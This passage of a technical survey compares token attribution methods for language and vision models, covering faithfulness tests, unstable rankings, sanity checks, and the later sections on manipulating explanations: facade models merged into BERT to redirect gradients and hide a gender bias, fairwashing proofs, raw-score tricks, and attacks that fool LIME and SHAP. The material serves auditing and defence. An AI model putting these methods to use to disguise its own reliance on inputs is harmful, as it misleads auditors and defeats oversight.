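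*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* averages over the whole vocabulary, which keeps the text complete but is an extreme form of the gap-filling that did badly in the comparison by Hase and colleagues. The paper covers eight models but only seven prompts, too few to rank its method against gradients. It also presents the score as a description of the distribution of texts, not of how the model reaches a decision.

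### Comparing methods that keep the same amount of text

Another way to soften the problem of damaged text is to use the scores themselves as probabilities. In a measure that Zhao and Shan introduced in 2024, a token with a score of 0.7 keeps its embedding in 70% of trials and has a zero vector in the rest. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show that this rewards methods with high average scores, because they keep more text. On film reviews with Llama 3.1, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and got a sufficiency of 0.132. Integrated gradients kept 18 tokens and got 0.089. (Higher is better for both measures here.)

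Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average matches a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Two tokens with scores of 0.64 and 0.16 average 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores become 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.6 and keep the same order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the resulting curve.

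They applied it to Llama 3.1 and Mistral on three classification and two text-generation data sets. On sufficiency, gradient times input beat random scores on both models, at 0.504 against 0.427 and 0.467 against 0.365, and it was the only method in the top three on both. On comprehensiveness, it beat random scores on one model, at 0.878 against 0.779, but scored slightly below them on the other, at 0.493 against 0.499. In the curves for film sentences with Llama, most methods beat random scores only when more than half the text could stay, whereas a reduced input keeps only one or two words.

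The paper also introduces Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention scores. It had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, 0.919 and 0.520. But the first figure depends on one data set, BoolQ, where scores are several times as high as on most of the others. Over the remaining four, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55, slightly behind both attention and a method that sets tokens' internal vectors to zero, at 0.57. On the second model, it led the next method by 0.003. It did not lead on sufficiency on either model.

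### Keeping the dot product but changing the backward pass

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) set the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens to zero and measured the remaining probability of the correct next token. They then repeated the measurement with the embeddings of all the other tokens set to zero instead. This is a fair test for gradient times input, which also uses a zero embedding as its baseline. The scores below, for Llama 3.1 8B, are the area under the second curve minus the area under the first, so higher is better.

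| Method | Factual completions | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient alone | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Attention, average | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Gradient times input was clearly better than random only on reading comprehension. Integrated gradients did better on all three tasks, as expected if saturation is part of the problem, but still did worse than average attention.

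The method that performed best was introduced in the same paper as the comparison. Like gradient times input, it scores each token by the dot product of its embedding with a vector from a backward pass. Its backward pass, however, replaces parts of the true gradient with simpler linear rules and treats the divisor in the normalisation layers as a constant. Ali and colleagues had found that treating the divisor as a constant accounted for most of their improvement. Together, the two results suggest that the dot product is a reasonable score but that the ordinary gradient is the wrong vector to use in it.

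Most of the new method's lead came from how well its top-ranked tokens preserved the answer. On reading comprehension, removing the tokens ranked highest by average attention did slightly more damage than removing the new method's top tokens. The same was true of last-layer attention on factual completions. The new method took 129 seconds on the reading comprehension data, while exact activation patching took about 5,400.

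### Influence that passes through the response

When a language model reasons in steps, a sentence in the prompt may affect the final answer only through an earlier sentence of the response. Most attribution methods for generated text ignore this indirect effect. Suppose an answer draws 80% of its support from an intermediate step and 20% from prompt sentence B, and the intermediate step depends entirely on prompt sentence A. A method that counts only the prompt's direct effects misses the 80% that comes from A and attributes the answer entirely to B.

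Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow both routes. They score the influence of every earlier sentence on each later one, set negative scores to zero, and scale the rest to sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these direct influences, the total influence over all routes is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

In the example, A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.2. The method relies on an existing attribution method to fill in $A$, so the paper can test several attribution methods with and without the graph.

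Walker and Ewetz's main test replaces prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with those ranked most important, and measures the area under the curve of the response's probability. A smaller area indicates a more faithful ranking. The graph improved all five base methods in every test reported in the main text, across two Llama models, two Qwen models and three data sets. They designed the graph they were testing, but the gain is consistent enough to take seriously.

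Integrated gradients still did worse in most of these tests. For multi-step questions with Llama 3 8B, the graph lowered the area for integrated gradients from 0.474 to 0.412, and for a method that replaces one sentence at a time from 0.341 to 0.307. The test favours the second method because it scores sentences by replacing them with the same tokens that the test uses. Integrated gradients also used only 20 steps, and a saturated model may need more.

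Integrated gradients did better on a different measure. Walker and Ewetz added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems and measured coverage, which is high when each relevant sentence receives a roughly equal share of the credit. With the graph, integrated gradients had the highest coverage of any method on Llama 3 3B (0.635) and Qwen 3 8B (0.580), but the lowest on Llama 3 8B (0.151). Coverage is closer to agreement with human highlights than to faithfulness, because an accurate ranking would score badly if the model relied mainly on one of the relevant sentences.

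## When rankings shift or are manipulated

A ranking method can do well on average even if its scores change sharply between two nearly identical inputs. These averages also usually come from models that nobody has manipulated, but a developer can give a model misleading gradients while leaving its predictions almost unchanged.

### Small edits that redraw a saliency map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked an image's saliency map instead of its label. They looked for the change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ that solves

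$$\max_{\boldsymbol{\delta}} \; D\big(I(\mathbf{x}), I(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta})\big) \quad \text{with every } |\delta_i| \leq \epsilon \text{ and the same predicted label}$$

Here $I$ is the saliency map, scaled to sum to 1, and $D$ measures how far two maps differ. One version of the attack lowers the scores of the highest-ranked pixels, another moves the map's centre, and a third raises the scores in a chosen region. Like the basic iterative method, all three take small signed steps, in this case 300. The map is based on a gradient, and the attack has to differentiate the map, so it needs second derivatives. These are zero in a network of ReLU units, so Ghorbani and colleagues computed the steps with a smooth approximation and used the resulting image on the original network.

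In tests on 512 ImageNet photographs, changes of up to eight brightness levels per pixel kept the labels the same and hardly moved confidence, but changed the explanation maps a great deal. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the highest scores moved to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack. Even random noise of the same size pushed more than 70% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels out of the top 1,000, although the overall shape of the map changed little. More recently, *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports steering CLIP's explanation maps towards a chosen target without changing its predictions.

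The second derivatives explain why this is possible. To first order, the gradient changes by $H\boldsymbol{\delta}$, and in an image with many pixels a lot of tiny changes can add up. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a model $S = g(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x})$, in which the relative change in a pixel's score is

$$\frac{(\mathbf{w} \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta})\, g''(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x})}{g'(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x})}$$

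This can grow with the number of pixels, but it is the same for every pixel, so the ranking doesn't change. The ranking can change only in a model with more than one non-linear unit.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that a ReLU network's output is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundaries. Suppose $z = 2\max(a, b)$, with $a = 1.01$ and $b = 1$. Gradient times input gives $a$ a score of 2.02 and $b$ a score of 0. If $b$ rises to 1.02, $z$ only goes from 2.02 to 2.04, but $a$ now scores 0 and $b$ scores 2.04. SmoothGrad softens the jump. With a noise level of 0.1, the average slopes for $a$ and $b$ are 1.06 and 0.94 before the change and 0.94 and 1.06 after it. The order still flips, but the slopes now show that the two inputs are nearly tied.

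Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the maps are correct in both cases, because the network's slopes did change. That is a fair defence of the gradient as a measure of local sensitivity, but it doesn't help someone decide what to delete, because the true effect of removing either $a$ or $b$ was never more than 0.02.

### Unstable rankings in language models

Trivial edits to text can also change a ranking. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) added one token to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the sets of important tokens before and after. The Jaccard index (the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either) averaged 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. If the two sets are the same size, an index of 0.45 means about 62% of the tokens in each set are also in the other.

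Rankings also change between training runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on film reviews with five random seeds, and found that the order of 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs was unstable. When it instead added random noise to the attention weights, 88% of pairs were unstable, and "extremely" and "poor" swapped places half the time. The paper attributes this to neighbouring words carrying overlapping evidence. If so, a model can rely on either word without losing accuracy, and there may be no stable order.

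Neither study used gradients. The DistilBERT scores came from attention, and the paper calls the result preliminary. Feng and colleagues' shifting heatmaps are closer to the gradient-times-input case, but deleting a word is a much larger change than adding an irrelevant token.

### Adding the same shift to every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether a map changes when the model's behaviour doesn't. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. For a shift $\mathbf{m}$, the second network needs only a new bias in its first layer:

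$$b_2 = b_1 - \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{m}$$

The shift cancels, so both networks have the same weights, predictions and gradients. Their plain gradient maps are therefore identical. Their gradient-times-input maps differ, because the shift changes each pixel's score by $m_i$ times its gradient. In the first network, black background pixels have the value 0 and can only score 0. In the second, they have the value −1 and can have nonzero scores, while the white pixels of the digit have the value 0 and can only score 0.

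Integrated gradients passed with a black image as the baseline and failed with a zero vector. When the shift was a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the method failed with every baseline tested. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method it averaged.

Gradient times input estimates the effect of setting a pixel to zero, which means black in the first network and white in the second, so its two maps may differ and both be accurate. Integrated gradients gives the same map for both networks if the baseline is shifted along with the image. The test is better evidence that a score is hard to interpret without knowing its baseline than that the methods are broken.

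The same problem can arise in a BERT classifier. Adding any vector $\mathbf{c}$ to every word embedding and subtracting it from every position embedding leaves the classifier's output unchanged. But a score that uses only the word embedding changes by $\mathbf{c} \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} f$, which can reorder the tokens. Using the mask token's embedding as the baseline $\mathbf{r}$ avoids this, because $\mathbf{c}$ cancels in the difference $\mathbf{e}_i - \mathbf{r}$.

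### Randomising the weights

A map can also be too stable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared their maps with those of normally trained networks. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

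Randomising the model's weights changed the maps produced by plain gradients. Guided backpropagation's maps barely changed even when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when it was calculated without the signs of the scores, but fell to about zero almost at once when the signs were included.

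The outline survives because multiplying an image by random gradients still produces something that looks like the image, especially where the background is zero. Similarly, a text token with a long embedding vector tends to have a large absolute score whatever the gradient is. Signed scores are less affected.

Later work disputes how much the tests prove. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the rank correlation for integrated gradients fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in the trained network and produced a visibly different map for a random network. Its failure in tests on ordinary photographs may therefore depend partly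 on the task.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make two stronger objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, they argue that the test favours noisy maps. A common measure of similarity between maps depends on their covariance, which is zero for unrelated noise, so a random map does very well on the test. Plain gradients in ReLU networks are noisy and benefit from this. Second, randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should still give the grass a low score.

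In their own test, which replaced parts of photographs with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did better than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Several of these researchers helped to invent relevance propagation, but their argument about noise doesn't depend on that. If the argument is right, the randomization test can't be used to rank methods. The argument is a weaker defense of a method whose maps barely change even when every layer is random, because no trained layers remain to explain the similarity.

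Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) treats low similarity after randomisation as evidence that its maps show what the model uses, but a noise map would also pass. Plain gradients pass, yet Shah and colleagues found that the pixels with the largest gradients were often less useful than those with the smallest.

### A second model that controls the gradient

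Wang and colleagues changed the model instead of the input. They trained a small transformer, which they call a facade model, to have large gradients on chosen tokens and to give every label about the same probability. If $a_j$ is the share of the total absolute gradient-times-input score that goes to token $j$, and $A$ is the set of chosen tokens, the facade $g$ minimises

$$-\lambda \sum_{j \in A} a_j \; - \; \mathbb{H}\big(g(y \mid \mathbf{x})\big)$$

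In "Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable", Wang et al. added the outputs of a facade model, trained to produce misleading gradients, to those of an ordinary BERT classifier. The classifier largely determines the combined model's predictions, while the facade largely determines its gradients. To hide the facade, they merged the two networks layer by layer into one that standard code for the larger version of BERT can run. They suggested reordering the weights and adding a little noise to disguise the structure further, but did not study how easily someone inspecting the model could still detect it.

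The merged models made the same predictions as the originals on 99% of film review sentences and 98% of SNLI pairs. On SQuAD, the version aimed at stop words lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 77.0% to 73.4%. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the top-scored token was one of the chosen tokens, before and after merging.

| Task and chosen tokens | Gradient times input | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
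|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, first token | 8.3 → 99.5 | 7.9 → 98.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| SNLI, first token | 0.6 → 98.3 | 1.1 → 97.1 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| SQuAD, first token | 0.5 → 49.0 | 0.4 → 62.7 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| Film reviews, stop words | 13.9 → 97.2 | 12.5 → 95.5 | 10.0 → 10.0 |
| SNLI, stop words | 5.1 → 79.2 | 4.9 → 72.1 | 4.0 → 3.9 |
| SQuAD, stop words | 12.1 → 40.8 | 12.8 → 40.3 | 7.9 → 13.6 |

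SmoothGrad gave almost no protection against manipulation. Integrated gradients protected well against it until Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the real model to have small gradients. After that, integrated gradients ranked the first token highest in 47.8% of film reviews, but in only 5.6% of SNLI pairs.

Input reduction on the merged model often left only stop words. The share of reduced film reviews made up entirely of stop words rose from 4.8% to 28.3%, and to 49.5% with a wider beam search. For SNLI premises it rose from 2.7% to 33.9%. SQuAD questions were hardly affected.

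HotFlip wasted edits in the same way. It could change the original model's prediction with one swap in 31.7% of film reviews. When the facade directed it to the first token, it needed two swaps to change the prediction in about the same share.

The most worrying experiment used a classifier that decides whether a biography describes a surgeon or a physician. Wang and colleagues chose its training data to make it rely on gender. Gender pronouns scored 15% above the average token by gradient times input before the classifier was merged with the facade, and 56% below it afterwards. They had trained the facade on film reviews, so someone hiding a bias might not need to train a new one for the task. Integrated gradients still gave the pronouns a high score.

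### Why matching outputs leaves the slopes free

A small addition to the earlier two-word model reproduces the pattern. Let $c$ stand for an irrelevant word such as "the", and let

$$z = 2\tanh(3a) + 0.5\,b + 4c(c - 1)$$

The last term is zero when $c$ is 0 and when $c$ is 1, so the word has no effect on any real sentence. Its slope at $c = 1$ is 4. These are the scores with all three words present, again with a noise level of 0.5 for SmoothGrad:

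| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.06 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Noise doesn't help because the slope is just as often above 4 as below it. Integrated gradients follows $c$ from 0 to 1, and the negative slopes in the first half cancel the positive ones in the second. Real facades are more complicated, but they also rely on the fact that tokens are separate points in embedding space, and a model's predictions on text don't determine its behavior between those points.

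Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give a general proof that gradient maps can be manipulated. Suppose that each input has $D$ numbers but real data vary in only $d$ directions. Then, for any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier that agrees with the first on all real data and whose gradient map differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most $d/D$, once the maps are suitably scaled. The proof also covers gradient times input and one form of relevance propagation. It doesn't show that such a classifier is easy to train.

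In one example, a bank scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The bank adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It can then add $1000\,(0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes})$ to the score without changing any decision, since this term is always zero. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so gender looks negligible.

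As a remedy, Anders and colleagues keep only the part of the gradient that points in directions where real data vary. In the loan example, this leaves 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes. It is harder to see how to apply this to text, because there are no small steps from one real sentence to another.

Gradients of raw scores are even easier to manipulate. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $q(\mathbf{x})$ to the raw score of every label. Softmax cancels it, so the probabilities stay the same for every input, but each raw score's gradient changes by $\nabla q$. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered an image classifier this way. Heatmaps for a football were badly distorted when computed from raw scores but unchanged when computed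 from probabilities. Integrated gradients and occlusion also fail if they measure raw scores, so probabilities are the safer choice for checking an unfamiliar model.

### Auditing someone else's model

An auditor who receives a model from its developer can't assume that its gradients show which inputs drive its predictions, even with full access to the weights. Good accuracy doesn't rule out manipulation, since the merged models kept theirs. Fine-tuning might remove a facade, but, as Wang and colleagues note, it also changes the model, so a new ranking would be hard to interpret.

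Comparing the gradient ranking with leave-one-out scores is a useful first check. It would expose the irrelevant word $c$, and should expose a facade like Wang's if the facade also has little effect on shortened texts. A mismatch is a reason to rely on the deletion scores, but it doesn't prove manipulation, because saturation and redundancy can also make unmanipulated gradients disagree with real deletions. Smoothing helps against accidental jumps at the boundaries of a ReLU network, but the results above give no reason to trust it against deliberate manipulation by a developer.

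Deletion's weakness is that it creates unusual inputs. If the auditor of the loan model sets income to zero and leaves taxes unchanged, the score changes enormously and income seems decisive. Developers can exploit this. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats a 2020 attack by Slack and colleagues, in which altered versions of a discriminatory model led LIME and SHAP to rank the discriminatory feature as unimportant. The paper's own test of explanations, AXE, scored the correct explanation above the false ones every time. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that such deception remains possible even when a model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations produced after the fact.

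Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that are as different as possible, since it is unclear whether one model could fool them all. An auditor with a specific suspicion can test it more directly. To check for gender bias in the biography classifier, the auditor can change "she" to "he" throughout each text, along with names and other cues, and count how many predictions change. Because the edited biographies are ordinary text, a developer can hide the bias from this test only by making the model treat the original and edited versions alike, which would mean removing much of the bias.
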